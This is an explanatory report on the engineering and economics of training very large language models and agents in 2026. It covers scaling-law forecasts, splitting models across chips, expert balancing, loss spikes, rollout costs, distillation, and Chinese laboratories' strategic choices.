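### Forecasting from small models

Laboratories instead test their choices on a scaling ladder, a series of small models of increasing size. Microsoft's ladder had five models with 18 to 42 layers, while MAI-Base-2 has 102. *Universal scaling law* (2026), which reanalyses these runs, estimates that the five had between 0.7 and 7 billion active parameters. It also gives the formula that Microsoft fitted to the models' final losses:

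$$L(C) = 0.696 + 0.428 \left( \frac{C}{10^{22}} \right)^{-0.177}$$

L is the loss on text kept out of training, and C is the number of operations. No amount of compute can bring the loss below the first term, 0.696. For 2.4 × 10^25 operations the formula gives a loss of about 0.80, and for ten times as many it gives about 0.77.

To make such a fit, researchers subtract the floor, E, from each loss and take logarithms:

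$$\log(L - E) = \log A - \beta \log C$$

If the floor is correct, the results fall on a straight line. Its slope gives the exponent β, and extending the line gives the forecast for the full-size model.

Small models have losses far above the floor, so their results give little information about where it is. Suppose a laboratory trains two models with 10^22 and 10^23 operations, and their losses exactly match Microsoft's formula, at 1.124 and 0.981. If the laboratory assumes a floor of 0.60, it can still draw a line through both points, but the line predicts a loss of 0.778 for the full run instead of 0.804. By Microsoft's formula, reaching 0.778 would take nearly five times as much compute. Training more models on the ladder would help, because their results would start to curve away from the line if the assumed floor were wrong.

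*Complex KDA* (2026) reports a milder case, in which two of the fitted exponents fell slightly when the researchers used a lower floor from earlier work. They concluded that larger experiments could still change the fit noticeably.

*Universal scaling law* forecast MAI-Base-2's final loss to within 0.3%, at about 130 times the compute, but it used three early measurements from the MAI-Base-2 run itself as well as data from small models. Even small errors matter at this scale because, by Microsoft's formula, lowering MAI-Base-2's loss by 0.3% would take about 14% more compute, and lowering it by 1% would take about 55% more.

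The small runs also have to resemble the large one. Microsoft repeated some of its training data, and a model learns less from a passage it has already seen. Microsoft therefore repeated data to the same degree in the small runs. Otherwise, the forecast would have been too optimistic.

Training settings that suit one design may not suit another. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that Alibaba's *Qwen* team had to refit its scaling law after changing the network and the training method for its next series. Under the new fit, the best settings were larger updates to the weights and more text per update, and separate tests confirmed both changes. The team also found that starting with small batches of text and gradually enlarging them brought no benefit and took 18.8% more updates. DeepSeek enlarged its batches gradually when it trained V4, so even experienced teams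 disagree about such basic choices.

The model with the lowest loss may not be the most useful one, either. In *ArchSpace* (2026), researchers trained several versions of a model with about a billion parameters. All the losses were within 1% of the lowest, but the lowest-loss version didn't have the best benchmark score. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, warns in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve large ones.

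### Splitting one model over thousands of chips

Training takes several times more memory than serving. For each weight, the chips usually store a gradient, which shows how changing the weight would affect the loss. They also keep a high-precision copy of the weight and running averages for the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. At a typical 16 bytes each, MAI-Base-2's 2.8 trillion weights would need about 45 terabytes. That is more than three of Nvidia's 72-chip systems can hold, and it doesn't include the text being processed.

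Laboratories combine several ways of dividing the work:

- **Data parallelism:** groups of chips hold copies of the model, process different text and average their gradients.
- **Pipeline parallelism:** different chips hold different layers and pass results along like an assembly line.
- **Tensor parallelism:** several chips share the calculations within one layer.
- **Context parallelism:** several chips share one long text.
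- **Expert parallelism:** different chips hold different experts, and each token travels to the ones it needs.

All of these require chips to exchange data, and a chip does no useful work while waiting for it. ZGCM-1's developers used 192 chips throughout. For texts of about 16,000 tokens, two chips shared each copy of the model, and each chip performed about 585 trillion operations a second. For texts of about 256,000 tokens, 16 chips had to share each copy, and each chip's speed fell to about 204 trillion operations a second. Part of the drop probably came from recalculating intermediate results that no longer fit in memory.

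A laboratory can hide much of the delay from sending data by sending it for one calculation while the chip works on another. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) estimates that each gigabyte a second of connection speed can support about 6.1 trillion operations a second in the expert layers. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second therefore needs about 160 gigabytes a second, and a much faster connection would help little.

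The choice of optimizer affects how a laboratory can split a model across chips. AdamW, long the standard, updates each weight separately, so the weights can be divided almost anywhere. Muon, which Moonshot and DeepSeek now use for most weights, needs the gradients for a whole matrix at once because it evens out the size of the update in different directions. DeepSeek therefore gave each chip whole matrices and padded the smaller loads, which usually increased memory use by less than 10%. *Dion3* estimates that Muon's extra calculations take about 2% of training time for Kimi K2 under favourable assumptions, but 17% in another setup.

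### Keeping the experts evenly used

Each mixture-of-experts layer in Kimi K3 has 896 experts, and its router sends each token to 16 of them. As codepointer explains, an expert learns only from the tokens it receives. One that gets more tokens early in training improves faster, so the router scores it higher and sends it even more. In the resulting failure, called routing collapse, the other experts stop learning and much of the model's capacity is wasted.

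An uneven load also slows training. If the busiest chip receives 50% more tokens than average, the layer takes about 50% longer, and the average chip is idle for a third of that time.

The usual remedy is to adjust each expert's score by a fixed amount after every update, lowering it if the expert received too many tokens and raising it if the expert received too few. DeepSeek V4 uses an adjustment of 0.001, so a score that is off by 0.2 takes 200 updates to correct. A bigger adjustment would be faster but could overshoot, and with nearly 900 experts, Moonshot found neither option good enough.

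Its replacement, Quantile Balancing, calculates the adjustment from the router's actual scores. If an expert's fair share of a batch is 1,000 tokens, the method finds the adjustment that would have sent it exactly 1,000 and applies it to the next batch. The load may still be uneven because the next batch contains different text, so Moonshot also copies overloaded experts onto less busy chips for a single step so that every chip processes the same number of tokens. Codepointer reports a proof that this always works if each chip has enough spare room. With 896 experts on 64 chips, each chip needs room for 14 extra experts.

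Equal loads save memory too, because Moonshot's system can reserve a fixed amount of space, while a conventional one has to allow for every token going to the same chip. Moonshot also halves the data sent to the experts for each token, from 7,168 numbers to 3,584.

There is still no standard way to balance tokens across experts. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) introduces another method for a model with 400 billion total parameters. DeepSeek V4 avoids the problem in its first three expert layers by assigning tokens to experts with a formula that stays fixed during training.

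### Sudden rises in loss

The loss normally falls throughout training, quickly at first and then slowly, but sometimes it jumps. An unusually large number in one layer can cause a large change to the weights, which can produce even larger numbers at the next step. The model may recover without intervention, or the developers may lose weeks of progress.

DeepSeek ran into these loss spikes while training V4. Its researchers could restart from a saved version of the model, but the spikes returned. They traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, and found that routing seemed to make those values worse. Their remedy, Anticipatory Routing, uses a slightly older version of the weights to choose the experts and the current version for everything else. This appears to break the cycle in which a bad update changes the routing and the new routing causes another bad update.

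Anticipatory Routing makes training about 20% slower, so DeepSeek turns it on only after a spike and turns it off later. DeepSeek also limits certain values in the experts to between −10 and 10. The researchers say both measures work but admit they don't fully understand why.

DeepSeek V4 also changes how layers pass results to one another. Each layer normally adds its result to a running total, the residual stream, which carries information from the first layer to the last. V4 has four parallel streams and learns how to mix them between layers. If the mixing made the signal 10% larger each time, the signal would be 335 times larger after V4 Pro's 61 layers. To prevent this, DeepSeek allows no negative numbers in the mixing table and makes each row and column add up to 1, so mixing can't make the overall signal larger. The method, called manifold-constrained hyper-connections, makes each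 pipeline stage take about 6.7% longer.

Moonshot took similar precautions with Kimi K3. It limited the values inside each expert to 100 and modified Muon to treat each attention head separately. An attention head is a part of the network that looks for relevant earlier tokens. According to study notes on the Moonshot AI report, Moonshot also trained K3's image-reading component from scratch because an existing one caused frequent spikes in the gradients.

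Some teams try to provoke instability before the full run. The Qwen team trained moderately large models with deliberately oversized updates and looked for designs that could tolerate them. The full training of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next then had no spikes. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) estimates the largest model that a given design can train stably. It predicts that its own design could be trained stably at sizes well beyond those tested, but confirming this would require training a larger model.

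Training at this size can be stable. Moonshot pretrained *Kimi K2* without a loss spike, and Arcee did the same with Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens. But labs have little reason to publish reports about runs they abandoned, so the published record probably makes training look smoother than it is.

### Arithmetic with fewer digits

Chips calculate faster and send less data when they use fewer bits for each number. In bfloat16, the usual 16-bit format, a number has only two or three significant digits. The next number it can represent after 256 is 258, so adding 1 to 256 gives 256. Many small changes to a weight could disappear in the same way, so laboratories usually keep a 32-bit copy of the weights.

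DeepSeek sends the experts' gradients between chips at 16-bit precision, which halves the traffic, and adds them up at 32-bit precision. Because of rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. DeepSeek rewrote parts of its software to keep the order fixed, which lets researchers replay a loss spike exactly while they look for the cause.

Very large numbers also cause trouble. Most of Kimi K3's attention layers keep a running memory of the text, parts of which fade with each token. One step of the calculation divides by the fraction that remains, which can be tiny. Moonshot limits the fading so that each part of the memory keeps at least 0.67% (e^−5) of its previous value after each token. Over a block of 16 tokens, the division can therefore multiply a number by at most e^80, or about 5.5 × 10^34, which is below bfloat16's maximum of about 3.4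 × 10^38. A block of 18 tokens could produce e^90, which is above it.

This small restriction lets K3 do the whole calculation on the part of the chip built for multiplying matrices. On an H100, that part is about 15 times as fast as the general-purpose circuits, according to codepointer. But if Moonshot had chosen the limit badly, the model might have lost information it needed.

### When chips fail

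A single broken chip can stop a run, because the other chips need its results. A run that uses many chips can therefore be interrupted often, even if each chip rarely fails. As an illustration, if each chip failed once every five years on average, a group of 16,000 would have about nine failures a day.

Laboratories save the model's state regularly and, after a failure, restart from the last saved copy. If each failure takes half an hour of repeated work and restarting, nine failures a day would waste about 19% of the time. Cutting the half hour to ten minutes would reduce the waste to about 6%. Saving more often helps, but each save takes time because it writes tens of terabytes to storage.

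Glenn Lockwood's notes on MAI-Base-1, Microsoft's previous base model, report 90.0% goodput on 8,192 chips. Goodput is the share of time spent on lasting progress, so failures and other interruptions took up about a tenth of the time. If MAI-Base-2 had the same goodput, its chips ran at about 20% of their 16-bit rating when they were working properly, instead of 18%.

### Finding enough good text

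MAI-Base-2 was trained on 50 trillion tokens, or 625 for each active parameter, and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 33 trillion, or about 670. At MAI-Base-2's ratio, a model with ten times as many active parameters would need 500 trillion tokens and 100 times as much compute. A laboratory could use less text per parameter, repeat more text or generate new text with other models, but each of these could reduce the benefit of the larger size.

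Laboratories have chosen their training data differently. Microsoft repeated data and avoided text written by language models, though avoiding that text probably made its data shortage worse. DeepSeek filtered out mass-produced and template-based web pages, because training on too much machine-made text can make a model worse over time. It also emphasized long documents such as scientific papers, and added records of agents' work in a later stage of pretraining.

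A large model can make good use of additional data. DeepSeek trained V4 Flash and V4 Pro on almost the same amount of text, but Pro has more than five times as many total parameters. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, Pro's base version scored 55.2 and Flash's scored 30.1. Flash scored about the same as Pro on several tests of reading and school mathematics, where storing more facts is less useful.

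### Getting more from each operation

A laboratory can also reach a lower loss with the same compute by improving the design. Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as K2. According to codepointer, the company fitted curves for both models and compared the compute each needed to reach the same loss. If the figure holds at full size, K3 needed 40% of the compute that K2's recipe would have taken to reach the same loss.

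One change in K3 was Attention Residuals, which let a layer draw on selected earlier results instead of only their running total. According to daily.dev's *The Fascinating LLM Architecture Breakthrough From Kimi*, they saved about 25% of training compute, and Moonshot validated them on a 48-billion-parameter model. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, puts the overhead at about 4% in training and 2% when the model runs.

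*Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) compares both companies' designs on small models. To reach the same loss, a standard network needed 1.35 times as much compute as Moonshot's Attention Residuals and 1.30 times as much as DeepSeek's hyper-connections. The researchers' own design did better, with a ratio of 1.58, but they had more reason to tune it carefully. If Attention Residuals had the same effect in K3, Moonshot's other changes together would account for a gain of about 1.85 times.

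These gains weaken the link between size and cost, because a company with better methods can train a larger model with the same chips. They also help companies that start later, since Moonshot and DeepSeek have published many of their methods and the balancing software that Moonshot used for K3 is free to download.

### Can a small company match a large model?

Magic reports that its pretraining recipe matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about one-fiftieth of the compute, for around $0.5 million. Its largest run, which cost about $4 million, did better than every open base model Magic tested. From fitted curves, Magic estimates that DeepSeek's recipe would need more than $100 million to match that result.

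Magic measured loss in bits per byte, which allows comparison between models with different tokenizers. If the passage in the earlier example, with a total loss of 900, is 5,000 bytes long, both models score 900 / (0.693 × 5,000), or about 0.26 bits per byte, however they split it into tokens. Magic tested the models on private code, recent research papers and worked solutions to mathematics problems. This table shows how many times more compute the other models used than Magic's curve requires for the same loss.

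| Test text | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nvidia Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| Research papers | 45 | 41 | 35 |
| Worked mathematics problems | 127 | 58 | 15 |

To make the comparison fair, Magic removed near-copies of its training data from the test sets, prepared the test documents with different software from its training documents, and had another company, Fireworks, check the rival models' scores. But the multipliers depend on small differences in loss. On private code, ten times as much compute lowered the loss of Magic's model from 0.202 to 0.194 bits per byte, a drop of 4%. In that range, a 1% error in a rival's score would change its multiplier by a factor of about 1.8.

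The multiplier also depends on the choice of text. DeepSeek V4 Pro's is 127 on worked mathematics problems but 21 on mathematics papers. Kimi K3 wrote the worked solutions, so they may favour models that trained on similar machine-written text. Magic deliberately gave less weight to subjects such as local news, sport and well-known people, and its headline figures don't cover them.

Magic's advantage would be smaller against newer rivals. If Kimi K3 really is 2.5 times as efficient as K2, Magic's lead over it would be 12 to 23 times on these three tests. That would still be large enough to show that a small company can reach a low loss on some kinds of text without a frontier laboratory's budget.

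However, a model can have a low loss on chosen text and still fall short of the frontier. On Magic's tests, V4 Flash's loss is only about 2% higher than V4 Pro's on code and 3% higher on research papers, yet Pro has far more factual knowledge. Two models with the same average loss can also differ on the rare, difficult passages that matter most for a particular job. Magic still has to train its base model to reason and use tools before anyone can compare it with a finished product such as Claude Fable 5.

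Magic also hasn't yet run into every problem that comes with size. Its largest training run used about 10^24 operations, roughly 1/24 as many as MAI-Base-2's. In 2024, its early attempts to train larger models "kept blowing up", and it had to fix its software, numerical precision and settings before it could make progress.

Mirendil claimed in October 2026 that one researcher, working with AI agents, had built a base model of 100 to 500 billion parameters for less than $10 million. These figures suggest that agents can do much of the engineering that once needed a large team, but they don't measure how well the model performs. Even at 500 billion parameters, the model would be less than a fifth the size of MAI-Base-2 or Kimi K3. At one byte per parameter, it would fit on a single eight-chip server, so Mirendil could avoid some of the hardest problems of spreading a model over many machines.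 At Magic's prices, $10 million would buy about a tenth of the computation that Microsoft used.

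## What happens when a very large model is also trained as an agent?

A larger model uses more computation for each token, and an agent processes far more tokens than a chatbot. These two increases multiply when a laboratory trains a very large model as an agent. The laboratory also needs enough memory to hold the model and the records of many agents at once.

### The cost of a rollout

Generating a rollout takes about two operations per active parameter for each token:

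rollout compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

The table applies this to 16 attempts at one task. The larger model has 80 billion active parameters, like Microsoft's MAI-Base-2.

| Active parameters | 16 answers of 500 tokens | 16 agent runs of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 3.2 × 10^14 operations | 6.4 × 10^16 operations |
| 80 billion | 1.3 × 10^15 operations | 2.6 × 10^17 operations |

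Switching from short answers to agent runs multiplies the compute needed by 200. Quadrupling the active parameters as well brings the total increase to a factor of 800. This estimate is too low for long runs because it leaves out the added compute for attention, in which the model compares each new token with earlier ones.

Runs of this length are realistic. Xiaomi reports that MiMo-V2.5-Pro used about 70,000 tokens per attempt on ClawEval, 40 to 60% fewer than Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 at similar performance. That implies those models used roughly 120,000 to 175,000 tokens per attempt.

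When Nvidia trained an agent for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), each update used 64 tasks with 16 attempts per task, and each attempt could last up to two hours. If a model with 80 billion active parameters wrote 100,000 tokens in each of those 1,024 attempts, generating the tokens would take 1.6 × 10^19 operations. Training on them would take about three times as many operations as generating them. A thousand such updates would use only about 0.3% of the computation that Microsoft used to pretrain MAI-Base-2.

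The number of operations is therefore a poor guide to the difficulty. If every update had to wait for a two-hour attempt, a thousand updates would take 83 days, however many chips the laboratory had. Chips also do less useful work per second in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that they reach 5 to 20% of their rated speed in reinforcement learning and 15 to 35% in pretraining.

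Wilhelm (2026) points out in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* that a larger model also gets fewer rollouts or updates from a fixed compute budget, because each token takes more compute.

### Two copies of the model

At one byte each, 2.8 trillion weights take up 2.8 terabytes before the system stores any of an agent's record. That is twice what the largest eight-chip servers of the 2023 to 2025 generation can hold.

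Training an agent usually requires two copies of the model in memory, one to produce rollouts and one to learn from them. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) describes how this was done at Applied Compute, a company that trains models for customers. The learning copy's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes in 16-bit precision. The optimizer needed another 12 bytes per weight, or about 34 terabytes, which the company kept in the servers' ordinary memory. Updating the weights in small pieces cut that by about a third.

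Long rollouts also required a lot of memory. When each chip processed about 100,000 tokens, the intermediate results of a single function in the expert layers took up more than 100 of the chip's 270 gigabytes. Feng and Bertoncini's team saved only the function's input and recalculated the rest when needed, which freed about 90 gigabytes. This and the change to the optimizer reduced the number of chips needed for each learning copy by about 40%.

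Saving a full copy of the model's training state, about 28 terabytes, to shared storage would have taken 75 to 90 minutes. Bypassing a cache in the operating system made saving 2.2 to 4.4 times as fast.

The copy that produces rollouts can use less precise weights. K3 runs well on two of the newer eight-chip servers in four-bit precision, but needs four in 16-bit. Feng and Bertoncini measured about the same gap between the probabilities that the two copies assign to the same token at either precision. They suspect that K3 tolerates four-bit rollouts because only 47% of the parameters it uses for each token are in low precision. The share is about 97% for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, so other models may not tolerate four-bit rollouts as well.

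After every update, the new weights have to reach the rollout copy. The serving software had multiplied two sets of K3's weights together in advance to save time, and it kept using the old result after the weights changed. This silently corrupted the rollouts until the team found the cause.

LoRA needs fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops software for serving models, used it on K3 with both jobs sharing the same chips. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 43.3% to 76.7% in 12 hours. The AIME is a mathematics contest, so this result is weak evidence of how well the method would work for long agent tasks.

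### Making long runs cheaper

A model normally stores numbers for each token in its record and uses them to process later tokens. These stored numbers are its key-value cache. Xiaomi reduces the cache with sliding-window attention. In six of every seven attention layers, each token can use only the most recent 128 tokens, while the seventh layer covers the whole record.

For a record of 100,000 tokens, seven ordinary layers would store 700,000 entries. Xiaomi's seven layers store 100,000 in the full layer and 128 in each of the other six, for a total of 100,768. This matches the nearly sevenfold reduction the company reports. For a 500-token answer, the design would save less than two-thirds of the cache, so it helps agents more than chatbots.

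In sparse attention, which DeepSeek uses, each token attends to a limited selection of earlier tokens from anywhere in the record. This saves computation, but the model must still keep the other tokens in case a later step selects them.

Moonshot AI took another approach with K3, in which about three-quarters of the attention layers keep a fixed-size summary of the text and the rest keep a compressed entry for every token. By codepointer's figures, a 100,000-token rollout needs about 3 gigabytes of cache. Running 1,024 such rollouts at once would need about 3 terabytes, more than twice the size of K3's four-bit weights. If every layer kept compressed entries, those rollouts would need about 11 terabytes. But for text shorter than about 2,900 tokens, K3's design uses more memory than compressed entries in every layer would, because the summaries don't shrink with the text.

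Moonshot AI's test on BrowseComp suggests that K3 can find relevant information in a very long record. K3 scored 91.2 when the harness condensed the record after 300,000 tokens, and 90.4 when the record could grow to a million. Moonshot also trained K3 on million-token rollouts, using a few hundred chips per experiment. This is unusual, as *LongStraw* (2026) reports that laboratories often train on 256,000 tokens or fewer and rely on the model to handle longer records later.

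Multi-token prediction speeds up text generation. A small added module guesses the next few tokens, and the full model checks them together, keeping the guesses up to the first one it rejects. This saves time because generating one token at a time leaves a chip idle while weights load from memory, and checking several tokens takes only one pass through the model. Xiaomi says the method roughly triples output speed and accelerates rollouts in training. LMSYS used a separate small model to make the guesses for K3, raising the speed of a single request from about 113 to 423 tokens a second. That would cut the time to write 100,000 tokens from about 15 minutes to about 4. The gain is usually smaller when the chips are busy with many requests.

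A slow model also leaves its sandbox idle. During K3's training, the model's work could take up about 98% of a sandbox's lifetime, according to codepointer. Moonshot therefore built sandboxes that it can pause in 133 milliseconds and resume in 49. While paused, they use no processor time or memory.

### Why a stronger base can be worth the cost

GRPO learns only from groups in which some attempts succeed and others fail. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, the chance that a group of G attempts has mixed outcomes is

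$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

For groups of 16, and the same 80-billion-parameter agent as before, this gives:

| Success rate | Groups with mixed outcomes | Operations per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 1.7 × 10^18 |
| 10% | 81% | 3.1 × 10^17 |
| 50% | almost 100% | 2.6 × 10^17 |
| 90% | 81% | 3.1 × 10^17 |
| 99% | 15% | 1.7 × 10^18 |

Raising the success rate from 1% to 10% cuts the number of rollouts needed to get a useful group, one with both successes and failures, by a factor of about 5.5. If a base model with five times as many active parameters raised the success rate that much, the savings could offset the extra compute it uses per rollout. A weaker model could make more rollouts per task instead, but at a 1% success rate it would need 168 to get both successes and failures 81% of the time.

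A stronger base model makes hard tasks useful for training but easy ones useless, so a laboratory may need harder environments to benefit from it. Nvidia measured how difficult its tasks were for the specific version of the model it was about to train. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning results depend on how well the problems suit the base model as well as on the amount of compute. It recommends covering more problems in runs with only a few updates and making more attempts at each problem in longer runs.

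A larger base is only one way to raise the success rate. Imitating examples first, as ROME did, is another.

### Does the same training work better on a larger base?

Few researchers have published controlled comparisons that give the same agent training to base models of different sizes. The closest evidence at frontier scale is a remark by Feng and Bertoncini, who trained K3 as a coding agent on a long task. Within a day, after 50 updates, K3 matched the performance that a model of roughly 300 billion parameters had taken several days to reach. They add that larger models generally improve faster on new tasks. But they don't say how many chips each model used, and the models probably differed in more than size. Applied Compute also sells training for K3.

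*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) is better controlled but covers reasoning in much smaller models, starting at 20 million parameters. The researchers saved each model at several points in pretraining, then used the rest of a fixed training budget for reinforcement learning on each saved version. With a small budget, using most of it for pretraining worked best, because extra reinforcement learning didn't make up for weak pretraining. With a larger budget, the best results came from using a larger share for reinforcement learning.

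In the larger models, reinforcement learning made the first attempt more likely to succeed but barely changed how often at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. It seems to have made the models more consistent rather than given them new abilities. The multi-turn agent experiments described earlier found the opposite, so whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities may depend on the task.

Smaller models can also beat larger ones after better training for a particular task. *KLong* (2026) reports that its 106-billion-parameter agent beat the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking by 11.28% on PaperBench, which tests how well agents reproduce research papers. KLong's developers tailored its training to PaperBench, though they also report gains on other coding benchmarks. Kimi K2 Thinking didn't receive the same training, so the result doesn't show how much its larger base model helped.

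### Dividing the compute

Post-training's share of compute has risen from the roughly 1% typical before reasoning models, but the largest laboratories have disclosed too little to show by how much.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI chips and data centres, says that OpenAI used the base model of GPT-4o for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. If that is right, 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone.

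The most specific disclosure comes from Cursor, which makes programming software. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than on pretraining the base model. Cursor had increased the reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same base. This case doesn't establish Digital Applied's broader conclusion that post-training now exceeds pretraining at frontier laboratories in general, because a company with a small base model can reach such a ratio with relatively little compute.

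Reinforcement learning's share of training operations can also understate its share of chip time. If it accounts for 10% of a model's training operations and runs at half the efficiency of pretraining, roughly in line with Epoch AI's assumptions, it takes about 18% of the chip-hours.

Researchers disagree about how far the shift should go. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord is sceptical of the new spending on reinforcement learning. He contrasts it with the years from GPT-1 to GPT-4, when OpenAI increased pretraining a millionfold and new abilities followed. Epoch AI replies that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that it has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, expected a return to larger base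 models once the easy gains from reasoning ran out, writing in a post quoted by Transformer that "pre-training isn't dead, it's just waiting for reasoning to catch up".

Theory also leaves the question open. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) studies a simplified network in which pretraining always receives the largest share of compute. As total compute grows, the best share for reinforcement learning first rises, then falls. The small-model experiments showed only the rise, but they may not have used enough compute to reach the fall.

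### Training a smaller model on a larger one's output

A laboratory can avoid many of these costs through distillation, which means training a small model to reproduce what a larger one does. In the simplest version, the large model completes tasks and the small one is trained to imitate the records. Alibaba trained ROME on such records from Claude and other stronger models.

Newer methods let the student make its own attempts and use the teacher to score each token. In the version that Moonshot used for K3, the score is based on

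$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

where y_t is the token that the student wrote, and y_{<t} stands for everything before it. If the teacher would have written that token with a probability of 0.5 and the student's probability was 0.1, the score is +1.6, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities were 0.01 and 0.2, the score is −3.0. Moonshot limits extreme scores. A 100,000-token rollout can thus provide a score for every token the student wrote, instead of a single reward at the end. The student can learn even if all 16 attempts fail.

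The teacher doesn't have to be larger than the student. Moonshot trained nine versions of K3, one for each combination of three areas (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort, then distilled them into the released model. Xiaomi also combined specialist teachers this way, as did Nvidia for the 550-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes Agents-A1, a small agent with 35 billion total parameters. Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory trained it on agent records averaging 45,000 tokens, then trained specialist teacher models and distilled them into one model covering six areas of work. Agents-A1 beat Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on several benchmarks, including one for following instructions and one for olympiad science problems. On BrowseComp it scored 75.5, well below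 the 91.2 that Moonshot reported for K3 a month later, though the two tests used different harnesses.

A small model can store fewer facts, so it may need to search for things that a larger model remembers. If its teacher is a larger model, somebody has to build that model first. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its data. Counting only the small model's own training would greatly understate the compute needed to develop such an agent.

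## How have the two changes altered the laboratories and their competition?

Agents and larger base models both need more chips than chatbots did, and few laboratories have enough for everything they want to do. Several have had to choose between products, or between serving customers and doing research. Some of the frankest public accounts come from people in China who made these choices.

### Zhipu's bet on coding

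Zhipu was one of the first Chinese companies to build a chat system, and in 2023 it wanted to get it online quickly. When the system launched, around August or September, about a dozen large models were already on the market, and none had attracted as many users as expected. Tang Jie told the AGI-Next conference in January 2026, as translated in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, that the underlying trouble was that chat alone doesn't solve real problems. He had thought chat might replace search, but Google reinvented itself.

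After DeepSeek's rise in early 2025, Tang decided that the "chat wars" were over. After intense internal debates, Zhipu gave priority to reasoning and coding. The other main option, according to ChinaTalk's translation of Tang's talk, was agents that do research and write long reports, and Zhipu continued some work on those. GLM-4.5 followed in July.

Tang called the bet the right one. He was speaking soon after Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong, so he had reason to present its strategy favorably. Zhipu also gave up relatively little, because its chatbot had never stood out. A company with hundreds of millions of chat users would find the same choice harder.

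Anthropic had already shown that a laboratory could succeed this way. Li Guangmi, who moderated the panel, said Anthropic had inspired Chinese companies by concentrating on businesses, coding and agents instead of trying to do everything. Lin Junyang admired how closely Anthropic worked with its business customers, and said its move into finance came from conversations with them. He also said that American companies selling access to models were surprised by how many tokens coding consumed, and that China had not yet seen demand on this scale.

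### Who pays for a stronger model

Yao Shunyu argued on the same panel that businesses want the strongest model, while most consumers hardly notice when a model improves. He gave the example of an employee who earns $200,000 a year and has ten tasks a day. The best model, at $200 a month, can do eight or nine of them, while a weaker one at $20 or $50 can do five or six.

If the ten tasks are equally valuable, each accounts for about $1,700 of the employee's monthly salary. Finishing three more is then worth about $5,000 a month and adds $150 to $180 in fees. This overstates the saving, since somebody still has to set the tasks and use the results, but even a tenth of it would cover the extra fees. Yao also pointed out that nobody knows in advance which tasks the weaker model will get wrong, so the employee has to spend more time checking its work.

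Most consumers, by contrast, use a chatbot as a better search engine. Yao said a chatbot's number of daily users often has little to do with the model's intelligence. If someone asks what to eat today, knowing the weather, the neighbourhood and what their spouse likes improves the answer more than using a bigger model.

If Yao is right, a laboratory that sells to businesses has much more reason to pay for a very large base model than one that sells to consumers. But he also said that businesses could get 10 or even 100 times the return from their existing models by deploying them better. Some customers also choose cheaper models. In *‘Raise a lobster’*, a Fortune article, Gordon (2026) notes that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and quotes a Boston Consulting Group consultant who says that "good enough and cheap" is sometimes the right tool. Yao's argument probably applies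 best to work like programming, where a hidden mistake can take hours to find.

Yao says selling to businesses is also harder in China because American companies are more willing to pay for software. Chinese developers of coding agents therefore have to look for customers abroad. The start-up MiniMax made more than 70% of its 2025 revenue outside China.

### More tokens and higher prices

Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, has said that a task can take 10 to 100 times as many tokens as a simple answer. He gave this and the models' larger size as reasons for raising prices. In the invented example of repairing the shop's sales program, the agent's finished record was 15 times as long as the chat, which is within his range.

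If the new model also uses three times as many parameters for each token, the computation for a task rises by a factor of 30 to 300. A company that charges a fixed monthly fee has to absorb the extra cost, limit how much people use the agent, or raise the fee. One that charges by the token passes much of the cost on to its customers. Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, said in June 2026 that more and more customers were expressing "token anxiety", and that some of his colleagues were watching their token use closely too.

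Higher use doesn't guarantee a profit. MiniMax's revenue grew 159% in 2025, to $79 million, but it spent more than three times that, $252 million, on research and development (R&D). Its net loss was $1.8 billion, so most of the loss must have come from something other than R&D.

### The OpenClaw craze

The demand that Lin had missed in China appeared within weeks. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger had released OpenClaw in November 2025. It runs on the user's computer, connects a model to email, calendars and messaging apps, and remembers what it has done. Users have to choose a model to run it. One Friday in March 2026, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen so that its engineers could install OpenClaw on their laptops. Other engineers charged 500 yuan, about $72, to install it at a customer's home or office, and also charged to remove it for people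 who changed their minds.

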